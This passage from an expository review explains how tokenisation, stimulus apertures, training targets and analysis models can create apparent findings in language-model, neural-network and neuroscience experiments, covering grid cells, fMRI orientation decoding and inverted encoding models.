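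Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found only a weak relation between how a tokeniser splits a word and whether models count its letters correctly. The word's length and the true count mattered more. When asked for a letter's position, models did worse if the letter lay inside a longer token. The counting result and the benefit of adding spelling can both hold because the two experiments make different comparisons. Uzan and Pinter compared words that all reached the models as tokens, with their letters hidden, while the spelling experiment compared hidden letters with visible ones.

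Models also learn a good deal about spelling from ordinary text. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94 per cent of single tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled only 59 per cent correctly. All the models tested got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time but did worse on later letters. A wrong answer about letters therefore does not show that the input format made the right answer impossible.

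### Digits inside tokens

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A tokeniser that takes three digits at a time from the left splits 1337 into 133 and 7, so 1337 has no token in common with 337, although both end in the same three digits.

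*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) isolates the effect in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers learned to add three-digit numbers, with the same architecture, training sums and training method. Some used one token per digit and others used one token per number, and this difference changed how well they did and how training progressed. The experimenters then gave the input and the output different formats and found that most of the effect came from the output format. A model that writes its answer digit by digit receives a separate correction for each digit, whereas a model that writes one token receives a single correction for the whole sum. An experimenter who blamed poor arithmetic on how a model reads numbers could therefore be overlooking the effect of how it writes them.

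The format also determines how many steps a model has for its calculation. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), small models trained from scratch did better with one-digit tokens than with three-digit ones. An encoding called BitTokens, which represents each number as a single token, did better still on comparisons and single-step calculations. But formats that spread a number over several tokens did better at finding the mean of several numbers, because the model could do part of the calculation at each token.

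Changing the tokens can also change the hidden representation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenisers on the addition of six-digit numbers. The network developed internal features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers when each number was split into two three-digit tokens, but not when most numbers were single tokens. GPT-2, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, has such features even for numbers that are single tokens. A linear probe of its token vectors recovered the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, but did no better than chance for 7 or 9. The last decimal digit alone determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10, so GPT-2's features follow the way we write numbers, even though its tokens did not show individual digits.

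Models with different input formats can also develop similar internal processing, as in Laakso and Cottrell's experiment. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that LLaMA 3 and OLMo 2, which read a number such as 147 as one token, still handle units, tens and hundreds along separate internal pathways. Gemma 2, which reads one digit at a time, does the same. The tokens therefore don't show how a model adds, and neither do its answers, since all these models got at least 98.5 per cent of the additions right.

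### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training text, but a different existing tokeniser for each. They asked the models simple questions in five languages, then altered the wording or typography without changing the meaning, for example by adding typing errors or removing accents. Accuracy was on average 24 per cent lower than on the original questions, with falls ranging from 17 to 27 per cent. The best tokeniser, TokenMonster, had only 32,000 tokens, built from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did well because it tends to split a word the same way wherever the word occurs.

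Decorative versions of ordinary letters, such as letters in circles, caused the largest average fall, 53 per cent. The model with the XGLM tokeniser lost only 11 per cent. Its tokeniser replaces decorative characters with plain ones, so the network never had to learn to recognise them.

Models with different tokenisers can be trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of text, because some tokenisers pack more text into each token. In *TokSuite* the amount ranged from about 100 to 471 gigabytes. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. Model size also made little difference. Models with the same tokeniser and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26, 26 and 22 per cent.

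Existing tokenisers differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the 14 models which feature matters. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of models whose tokenisers differ in one setting. The largest effect came from building the token list from English text alone, which made the models worse at predicting text across 31 languages. The models in these pairs were trained on the same number of tokens but not the same amount of text, so part of the effect may come from the difference in text. *TREX* (2026) cites an estimate by Lesci and colleagues that adding one token to the list, or removing one, can change the probability a model gives to the corresponding text by a factor of up to 17.

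### Errors in reading pictures

Models that accept pictures have to convert each picture into vectors before reasoning about it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every attempt at a group of four related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

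That share comes from questions chosen to expose failures, so it could be quite different in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

Extra reasoning time also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. We would expect this if converting the pictures had discarded the relevant detail, because later reasoning could not recover it. But the detail might instead survive in a form that the rest of the model cannot use, and the answers would look the same.

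Such errors complicate any test that uses pictures to study something else. *StateSight* (2026) asks models to work out a spatial arrangement from an image, and their most common error was misreading the image. A model that does this may still reason correctly, but about the wrong arrangement. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tries to separate misreading from faulty reasoning by keeping the reasoning simple. Ordinary people can reliably answer its 2,876 questions by looking, but the models still showed consistent weaknesses.

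### Grid cells and the format of the target

The format of the correct answers used in training can also shape a network's hidden representation. Neuroscientists have argued about this in connection with grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire whenever an animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, typically fire at one or a few spots. Several groups trained networks on path integration (tracking one's position from one's own movements) and found hidden units that resembled grid cells. This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells.

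In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but few developed grid-like units. The outcome depended on how the researchers coded the correct position. Networks trained on plain coordinates developed no grid-like units, and neither did those trained on simulated place cells whose activity fell off smoothly around a preferred spot. Grid-like units appeared when each simulated place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

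The reason lies in the spatial frequencies of the target. To make a peak with a ring, take a narrow bump of width w and subtract a bump twice as wide with the same total volume. The strength of a wave with frequency k in this shape is

S(k) = e^(−w²k²/2) − e^(−2w²k²).

S is 0 at k = 0 and peaks at about k = 0.96/w, where the wavelength, 2π/k, is about 6.5w. A network that has to reproduce such targets relies mainly on waves of that length, and three sets of these waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice. A plain bump has only the first term, which peaks at k = 0, so it favours no particular wavelength.

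If the two bumps in the formula have equal height instead of equal volume, the second term is four times as large, and the strongest component is again at k = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers had described bumps of equal height while their code used bumps of equal volume. When they trained networks on the equal-height version, the grids disappeared. The spacing of the grids also grew with the width the programmer chose, so it was not a prediction about the brain. When the simulated place cells varied in size and number of peaks, as real ones do, the networks still tracked position accurately but formed no grids.

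Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) agree in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the target matters. In their experiments, broad place cells led to square grids, and adding the inhibitory ring led to irregular patterns. Also requiring that hidden units never have negative activity led to triangular grids. This held for three architectures, including one that did no path integration. They regard the ring and the non-negative activity as conditions under which grids arise, and offer a mathematical theory of why.

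They also replied to the criticism directly. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the reply's three main points were that the theory had already covered the critics' results, that the grids survive changes in the width of the target, and that plain bumps can produce grids with the right settings. The critics answered that the new code for plain bumps used a more complicated network, which produced square grids that vanished when they reduced dropout, the random silencing of units during training. They also tested target widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids appeared at some widths and not at others, whereas the reply's tests covered 11 to 13 centimetres.

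By this stage the two sides largely agreed that the shape of the target controls the lattice, but disagreed about whether real place cells justify that shape. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, think sensitivity to settings is not a fatal objection, because the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the ring a more serious problem because plain bumps fit real place cells better. They also note that without path integration, the model grids fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees, a pattern that experimenters do not see in animals. Adding path integration lines the grids up, so the target alone does not explain their alignment.

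Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, obtained grid-like units without any place-cell target. Their network received incomplete sensory signals and information about its own movements, and learned to predict the next sensory signal. In one run, 58 of its 2,048 units were grid-like and 307 were place-like. But the result depended on the rule that each neuron must be either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. When they dropped that rule, the number of grid-like units among those without direct input fell from 58 to 3. They also used a much lower threshold for calling a unit grid-like than Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had, 0.3 instead of 0.8. Finally, they generated similar sensory signals for nearby places, so some of the spatial structure reached the network through its input encoding.

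## How the stimulus can create apparent organisation in the visual cortex

In the grid-cell experiments, part of the lattice came from the target signals the researchers chose. Vision scientists have met a similar problem in studying the human brain, where the window around a striped pattern can make the visual cortex seem to contain a map of orientation.

### Reading orientation from large voxels

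The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond best to edges or stripes of a particular orientation, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in blocks of tissue called voxels, which are usually 2 to 3 millimetres wide. According to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*, a typical voxel contains about 25 columns with a range of preferences, so those preferences should largely cancel out.

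Yet in 2005, as de Lange and Ekman (2018) recount in *Framing orientation selectivity*, two research groups could tell from fMRI which orientation a person was looking at. They used decoding, in which a program called a classifier learns from examples which pattern of activity across many voxels goes with each orientation, then identifies the orientation from new activity.

One explanation was that each voxel samples an uneven mix of columns by chance. Suppose a voxel contains 25 columns, each equally likely to prefer vertical or horizontal stripes. The number of columns preferring vertical then has a standard deviation of √(25 × ½ × ½) = 2.5, so a split of 15 to 10 would not be unusual. Real columns alternate more regularly, which makes the imbalances smaller, but a classifier can combine weak preferences from hundreds of voxels.

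The other explanation was a coarse map of orientation preference across V1. V1 is laid out like the visual field, so neighbouring places in the scene activate neighbouring places in the cortex. Several groups had found that a voxel tends to respond most strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. Voxels for places directly above or below the centre respond most to vertical stripes, and those for places to the left or right respond most to horizontal ones. With this radial bias, a classifier can tell orientations apart without any imbalance between columns.

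*Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) describes an earlier test of the two explanations. Heeger, Merriam and another colleague shifted the slices of brain that the scanner recorded by 1 millimetre, half the width of a voxel. This changed the mix of columns in each voxel, which should have ruined any decoding that relied on it. Accuracy stayed the same, which favours the coarse map, although that map might itself come from the stimulus.

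### How an aperture changes a grating

Experimenters usually show a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) inside a round or ring-shaped window called the aperture. In 2014, Thomas Carlson showed in a simulation that the aperture's edge could produce a radial bias. Roth and colleagues extended this explanation from edges to any change in contrast and called the effect vignetting.

An endless grating is a single wave, with one orientation and one spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field). An aperture multiplies the grating by a second pattern, which is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside. Near an edge, this pattern changes only across the edge, so we can build it from waves that vary in that direction. We call the frequency of one of these waves a and the frequency of the grating k.

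If the stripes run parallel to the edge, the two waves vary in the same direction, x, and their product is

cos(2πkx) × cos(2πax) = ½ cos(2π(k + a)x) + ½ cos(2π(k − a)x).

The orientation stays the same, but the energy moves to the frequencies k + a and k − a. If the stripes meet the edge at right angles, the aperture's wave varies in the other direction, y, and the product is

cos(2πkx) × cos(2πay) = ½ cos(2π(kx + ay)) + ½ cos(2π(kx − ay)).

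These two waves tilt in opposite directions, and both have frequency √(k² + a²). For k = 1 and a = 0.5, stripes parallel to the edge give frequencies of 1.5 and 0.5, while stripes at right angles to it give 1.12 for both waves.

Neurons that respond best to a frequency of 1 pick up more energy at 1.12 than at 0.5 or 1.5. Adding up the responses of neurons with every preferred orientation removes the effect of the tilt but not the effect of the change in frequency. The total is therefore larger for stripes that cross the edge than for stripes that run along it. Stripes that cross a circular edge at right angles point towards the centre, so the total shows a radial bias even though it gives every orientation equal weight.

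Roth and colleagues confirmed this with a model of V1 made of filters tuned to six orientations and 15 spatial frequencies. They gave it the stimuli from an earlier fMRI experiment: gratings at 16 evenly spaced orientations, inside a ring from 5 to 9 degrees from the centre of gaze. To simulate a voxel, they added the outputs for all six orientations at each location. The simulated voxels still responded most to radial stripes. The ring had blurred edges. Blurring extends the effect over a larger part of the visual field but does not remove it, because a gradual change in contrast also spreads the energy.

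### Rings and wedges

If the aperture causes the bias, a different aperture should change it. Roth and colleagues multiplied their gratings by either a radial modulator, made of concentric rings, or an angular modulator, made of wedges like slices of a pie. Stripes that point towards the centre cross the edges of the rings but run along the edges of the wedges. The model therefore predicted a radial bias with rings and the opposite bias with wedges.

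Thirteen volunteers were scanned while they viewed a grating behind rings or wedges. The grating went through 16 orientations every 24 seconds while the rings or wedges stayed still, so the rings or wedges alone could not make the response rise and fall with orientation. As predicted, the preferred orientations of V1 voxels shifted by 90 degrees between rings and wedges. A voxel that responded most to vertical stripes behind rings tended to respond most to horizontal stripes behind wedges.

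Roth and colleagues' classifier was highly accurate when they trained and tested it on the same modulator. When they trained it on one modulator and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell below chance. Accuracy would have been near chance if the two sets of responses had been unrelated, so the below-chance result means that the classifier's errors were systematic. When they shifted the orientation labels of one set by 90 degrees, accuracy recovered almost to its level within a single modulator. They suggest that the small remaining gap arose because both modulators had the same circular inner and outer borders, which would have kept some voxels from reversing.

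The predictions for individual voxels were much less accurate. The correlation between predicted and measured preference was 0.26 for the rings and 0.20 for the wedges. Roth and colleagues point to errors in locating each voxel's part of the visual field, in measuring its preference and in aligning scans from different days. De Lange and Ekman call the correlations modest and think there could be other sources of orientation information. The reversal across the whole population is strong evidence that vignetting affects the measurements, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

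Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, repeated the experiment with 16 people. While people were looking at the gratings, classifiers again failed to generalise from one modulator to the other in early visual cortex. But they did generalise when people had to remember an orientation for 12 seconds after the grating disappeared. During the delay, activity in V1 formed a line across its map of the visual field, at the angle of the remembered stripes. The aperture therefore can't explain the decoding of remembered orientations. But the decoding still doesn't require neurons tuned to orientation, because lines at different angles pass through different places on the map.

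Many conclusions from earlier decoding experiments still hold. One of the 2005 experiments showed that activity in V1 can be used to tell which of two orientations a person is attending to, and this is true whatever makes the orientations distinguishable. Claims about how neurons are tuned are less secure, whether they come from a classifier or from a channel model fitted to the same kind of data.

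### Orientation maps from untuned neurons

Vignetting can also produce an orientation map from neurons that have no preferred orientation. Researchers had found that mice seemed to have orientation maps in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, and that these maps changed with the size, shape and spatial frequency of the stimulus. In *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model*, Kuo, Gardner and Merriam (2025) simulated neurons that respond to a small disc of the visual field and are inhibited by light in a ring around it. Such a neuron is circularly symmetrical, so it cannot favour any orientation. The simulated population still produced maps like those in the mice, with strong radial preferences along the edges of the stimulus.

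When the stripes became fine enough, the simulated preferences also switched from radial to the opposite, as they had in the mice. This follows from the two products above. Suppose the neurons respond best to a frequency of 0.5 and the grating has a frequency of 1. Stripes parallel to the edge put some energy at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while stripes at right angles to the edge only produce frequencies above 1, so the parallel stripes now get the larger response.

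The model did not explain why some neurons in the mice kept their preference when the aperture changed. To account for them, Kuo and colleagues had to include neurons with a real orientation preference. They argue that researchers should stop looking for a perfect stimulus and instead compare how well models with and without orientation tuning predict the responses to whatever stimulus they use.

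Filling the whole screen with stripes doesn't avoid the problem, since the screen has edges too. In one experiment on mice, the screen was 75 degrees wide. Roth and colleagues point out that mouse neurons respond to such large regions of the visual field that many of these regions may still have overlapped the screen's edges.

Similar concerns apply to motion. In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) used activity in V1 and three motion areas to decode whether dots were moving towards or away from a volunteer. They concluded that biases tied to position in the visual field could explain the result in V1 and in one of the motion areas, MST. As a control, they rotated the image in each eye by 90 degrees. For stimuli that relied on differences between the two eyes, this removed the impression of movement in depth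 but kept the same amount of motion in each eye. Decoding then became less accurate in the motion area FST but not in neighbouring MT, which suggests that activity in FST depends more on what people perceive. Only seven people took part in the control.

### A real map behind the artefact

A reversal between rings and wedges shows that vignetting has a larger effect than neural tuning, but it doesn't rule out a real orientation map. Suppose neural tuning makes a voxel respond 1 unit more to radial stripes than to stripes at right angles to them. Vignetting adds 5 units to this difference with rings and subtracts 5 with wedges. The measured differences are then 6 and −4, so the preference reverses even though the neurons have a real radial bias.

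Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, looked for the smaller effect in a very large fMRI dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes over 30 to 40 sessions. They fitted two models to each voxel. The full model had a separate weight for each combination of eight orientations and seven spatial frequencies, plus a constant, for 57 parameters in total. The constrained model summed the eight orientations at each frequency, leaving seven weights and a constant. It could reproduce vignetting but had no orientation preference of its own.

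They fitted the models to half of the pictures and tested them on the other half.

| Share of variance explained in new pictures | Full model (57 parameters) | Constrained model (8 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean across voxels | 3.11% | 3.10% |
| Median across voxels | 2.04% | 2.12% |

The orientation weights could describe orientation correctly and still seem useless on these figures alone, because the 49 extra parameters can also fit noise, which makes predictions for new pictures worse. In voxels with a weak signal, this harm can outweigh any benefit from the weights. The full model did better relative to the constrained one in voxels with clearer signals, and its advantage correlated with a measure of signal quality at 0.24.

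To find each voxel's preferred orientation, they calculated how the fitted full model would respond to gratings. The preferences changed smoothly across V1 and formed a roughly radial map, which was clearest along the horizontal and vertical lines through the centre of gaze.

They then checked whether vignetting could have produced this map. They subtracted the constrained model's predictions from the data and fitted the full model to the residuals. The map hardly changed. When they fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions instead, the preferences formed no pattern.

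This check is weaker than it looks, because the constrained model is a special case of the full one in which all orientations have equal weights at each frequency. With ordinary least-squares fitting, which was used here, subtracting the constrained model's predictions subtracts those equal weights from the full model's weights. For example, weights of 5 for vertical and 3 for horizontal become 1 and −1 when we subtract 4 from each. The difference between orientations is still 2, so the map was certain to remain. The full model had already accounted for the vignetting that the constrained model predicts.

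The shape of the map is better evidence. Overfitting would have scattered the preferences at random instead of arranging them smoothly. The models may still have described vignetting incorrectly, since Roth and colleagues acknowledge that its size depends on how a model scales the outputs of its filters. But because the photographs were square, leftover vignetting should favour horizontal stripes near the left and right edges and vertical stripes near the top and bottom, producing a map with only two preferred orientations. Along the diagonals, where such a map differs most from a radial one, the measured preferences were closer to radial.

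V1 therefore probably has a coarse radial map, like the one that earlier experiments with circular apertures seemed to reveal. Those experiments were poor evidence for the map because vignetting would have produced a radial pattern even without one. Discovering this confound removed the evidence for the map but did not show that the map was absent.

The responses also do not show what causes the map. V1 could contain more neurons that prefer radial orientations, or those neurons could fire more strongly. Either would increase the response of the whole voxel.

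Researchers still disagree about how much the columns contribute. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, found neighbouring 2-millimetre voxels with reliably opposite preferences, which a smooth map of the whole area cannot fully explain. Olman (2025), in *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI at 0.6 mm*, scanned people using voxels narrower than a column. Individual voxels' preferences did not match between the first and second halves of a session, but the radial bias was reliable. Smaller voxels give noisier signals, so this mismatch does not show that columns contribute nothing.

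### Leaving out the best stimulus

A stimulus set can also mislead because of what is missing from it. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021) demonstrated this in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, using a network whose ground truth they knew. They trained it to sort small pictures into ten classes, including trucks, cars, ships and several animals, and then treated the output unit they had trained to respond to trucks as if it were a neuron in an experiment.

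When the network was shown pictures from all ten classes, whether a picture contained a truck explained 61 per cent of the variance in the unit's response. With trucks left out, the unit responded most to cars among the remaining nine classes, and whether a picture contained a car explained 30 per cent of the variance. An experimenter who had never shown it a truck would probably have called it a car unit.

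The unit responds more to cars than to the other eight classes, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it responds to cars best of all. More pictures from the same nine classes would not reveal this mistake.

Bae and colleagues describe a similar case in real brains. Researchers had long tested V1 neurons mainly with simple oriented patterns and described them as orientation detectors. When another group showed awake macaques a much wider range of patterns, they found that many neurons in the upper layers of V1 were highly selective for curves, corners and junctions. Most of these neurons also responded to orientation, so the earlier measurements were accurate but incomplete.

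Two properties can also vary together in a stimulus set. Researchers often classify neurons in the brain's touch area by comparing their responses to a gentle brush stroke and a painful pinch from forceps, but a brush and forceps also differ in texture. Bae and colleagues cite an experiment that separated pain from texture and found that most neurons that had seemed to signal pain were responding to texture.

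### Measured dimensionality

The stimuli also limit how complex neural activity can appear. If researchers record 10,000 neurons, the average response to each picture is a point in a space with 10,000 axes. The linear dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which these points vary. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, and n points vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. With 32 pictures, the average responses can't have more than 31 dimensions, even if responses to a larger set of pictures could have many more.

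In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings, published in 2019, of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They focused on one mouse that had been shown several sets of stimuli. They estimated both the linear dimensionality of the responses and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position among them. A circle, for example, has two linear dimensions but an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies any point on it.

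| Stimuli | Linear dimensions (95% of variance) | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 natural images | about 1,200 | 215 and 189 in two recordings |
| 32 natural images | about 28 | about 20 |
| 32 gratings | about 27 | about 12 |

Fadanni and colleagues tested whether the high linear dimensionality came from a simple but strongly curved arrangement, like a long line folded through many directions. They found no significant curvature, so the responses to the 2,800 images seem to need many coordinates. But the brain was the same in every row of the table, and using fewer images reduced the intrinsic dimension to about a tenth. A researcher who used only the 32 natural images could have mistaken the limits of the experiment for a property of the visual cortex.

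The variety of the stimuli matters as well as their number. The researchers who made the recordings ranked the dimensions by how much the responses varied along them. For natural images, the variance along the nth dimension was roughly proportional to 1/n, and it fell faster when the stimuli had fewer dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, a 1/n pattern puts 39 per cent of the variance in the first ten. A 1/n² pattern would put 94 per cent there, and the activity would look much simpler.

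It therefore helps to measure the stimuli in the same way as the responses. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* did this for three films. It took 24 dimensions to account for 90 per cent of the pixel variance in a film of gratings, 64 for natural scenes and 459 for random noise.

Simple tasks can have the same effect as simple stimuli. Fadanni and colleagues also trained networks with 256 hidden units on 20 tasks, such as pointing in the direction of a signal or choosing the stronger of two signals. For the pointing tasks, the hidden representation had an intrinsic dimension of about 2.5, although 256 units could support a much higher one. Two coordinates, the direction and the time since the start of the trial, account for most of this dimensionality.

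## How the analyst's model of the stimulus can return as the finding

Even with well-chosen stimuli, researchers need a model to turn the responses into a claim about the brain, and the result can come from the model itself. This can happen with the inverted encoding model, which vision scientists apply to fMRI and EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp). It produces a curve that looks like a neuron's tuning curve, but much of the curve's shape comes from an assumption the analyst made at the start.

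### From channels to voxels and back

A neuron's tuning curve plots its firing rate against a property of the stimulus, such as orientation. Since fMRI can't record single neurons, the analyst assumes that each voxel contains a mixture of channels, which are groups of neurons with the same preference. Liu, Cable and Gardner (2017), in *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width*, used eight channels with evenly spaced preferred orientations. Each had a single-peaked response curve like those of real V1 neurons. The method has four steps:

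1. Calculate how strongly each assumed channel would respond on each trial. These numbers form a table R, with a row for each trial and a column for each channel.
2. Use some of the trials to fit a table of weights, W, which gives each channel's contribution to each voxel. If B holds the voxel responses, the model is B = RW + noise.
3. Take the voxel responses from the remaining trials and work backwards through the weights to estimate the channel responses.
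4. Line up the trials so that the channel preferring the true orientation is always in the middle, then average them.

Researchers call the result a channel response function. It has a peak if the voxels carry information about orientation. Each hemisphere's V1 receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, so the function should be flat for gratings on the same side as the hemisphere being analysed, as it was in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

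Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, point out that doubling the assumed channels' maximum response doubles the height of the recovered curve, although the brain data are the same, so the height does not measure neural activity.

### The derivation

Gardner and Liu proved that the shape of the curve is arbitrary too. With ᵀ for swapping a table's rows and columns, the weights that best fit the first set of channels are

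W₁ = (R₁ᵀR₁)⁻¹R₁ᵀB.

Now replace each channel with a weighted sum of the original ones, using an invertible matrix P, so that R₂ = R₁P. The best weights become

W₂ = (R₂ᵀR₂)⁻¹R₂ᵀB
= (PᵀR₁ᵀR₁P)⁻¹PᵀR₁ᵀB
= P⁻¹(R₁ᵀR₁)⁻¹(Pᵀ)⁻¹PᵀR₁ᵀB
= P⁻¹W₁.

The predicted voxel responses stay the same because P and its inverse cancel:

R₂W₂ = R₁PP⁻¹W₁ = R₁W₁.

Analysts often check a model by predicting responses to stimuli left out of the fitting, but this check can't distinguish the two sets of channels. Each new channel is the same weighted sum of the old ones at every orientation, so P cancels for the left-out stimuli too.

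P does not cancel when the analyst works backwards. If V holds the voxel responses from new trials, the estimated channel responses are

R̂₁ = VW₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

and substituting P⁻¹W₁ for W₁ gives

R̂₂ = VW₁ᵀ(P⁻¹)ᵀ(P⁻¹W₁W₁ᵀ(P⁻¹)ᵀ)⁻¹
= VW₁ᵀ(P⁻¹)ᵀPᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)⁻¹P
= R̂₁P.

When the analyst changes the assumed responses, the recovered responses therefore change in exactly the same way. Gardner and Liu note that colour matching leaves the same linear ambiguity in the cone sensitivities.

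For example, suppose there are four orientations, each with its own channel. A single-peaked channel responds 1 to its own orientation and 0 to the rest. A two-peaked channel also responds 0.5 to the orientation at right angles to its own. One voxel responds 2 to vertical stripes, 1 to horizontal stripes and 1.5 to each diagonal. The table lists the channels in the order vertical, first diagonal, horizontal, second diagonal. The last column assumes no noise and enough different voxels to work backwards.

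| Assumed channels | Weights for this voxel | Channel responses recovered from vertical stripes |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two peaks | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0.5, 0 |

For horizontal stripes, the first model predicts a response of 1 from the horizontal channel alone, and the second predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the vertical channel. The weights are also ambiguous, since only the first model gives the horizontal channel any weight in the voxel.

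### A two-peaked curve from single-peaked neurons

Gardner and Liu demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They gave each of 100 voxels a random mixture of neurons with single-peaked tuning curves, then presented eight orientations 27 times each. They analysed the data with channels that had two peaks about 67 degrees apart. With little noise, the recovered curve had two peaks, although no simulated neuron did. The two-peaked channels explained exactly as much of the variance as single-peaked ones. Even a matrix P of random numbers fitted the data equally well, and the resulting channel responses looked random.

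With more noise, the two-peaked channels produced a curve with one peak. An analyst comparing the noisy and clean data might have concluded that the brain had switched from one kind of representation to another.

Comparing how well models fit can still help distinguish them if no invertible matrix connects their channels. Gardner and Liu cite Brouwer and Heeger, who concluded that six hue-tuned channels described colour responses in the visual area hV4 better than four cone-opponent channels did.

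### Why noise changes the width

Two years earlier, Liu and colleagues had found that the width of the curve is also hard to interpret. Single-neuron recordings had shown that the width of orientation tuning does not change with contrast. But when six volunteers viewed gratings at 80 and 20 per cent contrast, the half-width at half-height of the curve recovered for V1 was 25.6 degrees at high contrast and 42.0 degrees at low contrast.

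To find out why, they simulated voxels and set the noise so that the simulated curve matched the high-contrast data. They then reduced every neuron's response by 42.2 per cent, the fall they had measured in the real voxels, without changing the neurons' tuning or the noise. The simulated curve widened and matched the low-contrast data reasonably well.

The widening arises because noise in the training trials distorts the weights. We can think of the curve as the sum of a coarse component, which changes slowly with orientation, and finer components, which make the peak narrow. Working backwards through the weights preserves roughly this fraction of each component:

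signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

Suppose the signal variance is 9 for the coarse component and 1 for the fine one, and the noise variance is 1. The analysis keeps 90 per cent of the coarse component and 50 per cent of the fine one. If the neural responses halve and the noise stays the same, the signal variances fall to a quarter, and the analysis keeps 69 per cent and 20 per cent. The curve is wider because the fine component has lost a larger share.

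Without noise, the fraction is 1 for every component, and the analysis returns the assumed channels however the neurons are tuned. Liu and colleagues found this in simulations with tuning half-widths from 5 to 40 degrees. At a given level of noise, neurons with broader tuning produced broader curves, but the differences shrank as the model fitted better. Comparing only conditions in which the model fits equally well does not solve the problem, because broader tuning makes the fit worse.

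### The defence

Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, agreed that nobody should infer the tuning of single neurons from these curves, because many combinations of neural responses can produce the same voxel response. They said the method was always meant for comparing how a whole population represents a stimulus under different conditions, for example with and without attention.

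They also noted that Liu and colleagues had fitted separate weights for each contrast. The two curves could therefore differ because of the weights, the new responses, or both. They recommended a fixed model, with one set of weights for all conditions, fitted to a separate task or to equal numbers of trials from each condition.

Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) replied to Gardner and Liu's derivation in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*. They argued that the curve is not arbitrary once the analyst has stated the channels, because anyone who knows the transformation P can reverse it. In their simulation, neural responses were 1.8 times as large in one condition as in the other. With the model fixed across conditions, the stronger condition gave the larger curve, whether the channels had one peak or two.

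A fixed model removes the effect in Liu and colleagues' simulation because the weights are the same for both contrasts and noise in the new trials averages out. If every neural response falls by 42.2 per cent, the average curve also falls by 42.2 per cent at every point and keeps its width. Sprague and colleagues were more cautious in 2018, accepting that the curve might still widen at low contrast under a fixed model. They said this would show a poorer population-level representation rather than broader neural tuning.

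Some comparisons still depend on the choice of channels even when that choice is stated. Suppose single-peaked channels give the responses (1, 0, 0, 0) in one condition and (1, 0, 0.2, 0) in another, so the peak is 1 in both. With the two-peaked channels from the earlier example, the same data give (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and (1.1, 0, 0.7, 0), so the peak rises from 1 to 1.1. Both analyses show a difference between the conditions, but whether the peak changes depends on the channels. An overall change in scale, as in the simulation by Sprague and colleagues, avoids this problem because multiplying by P preserves the ratio between the two curves.

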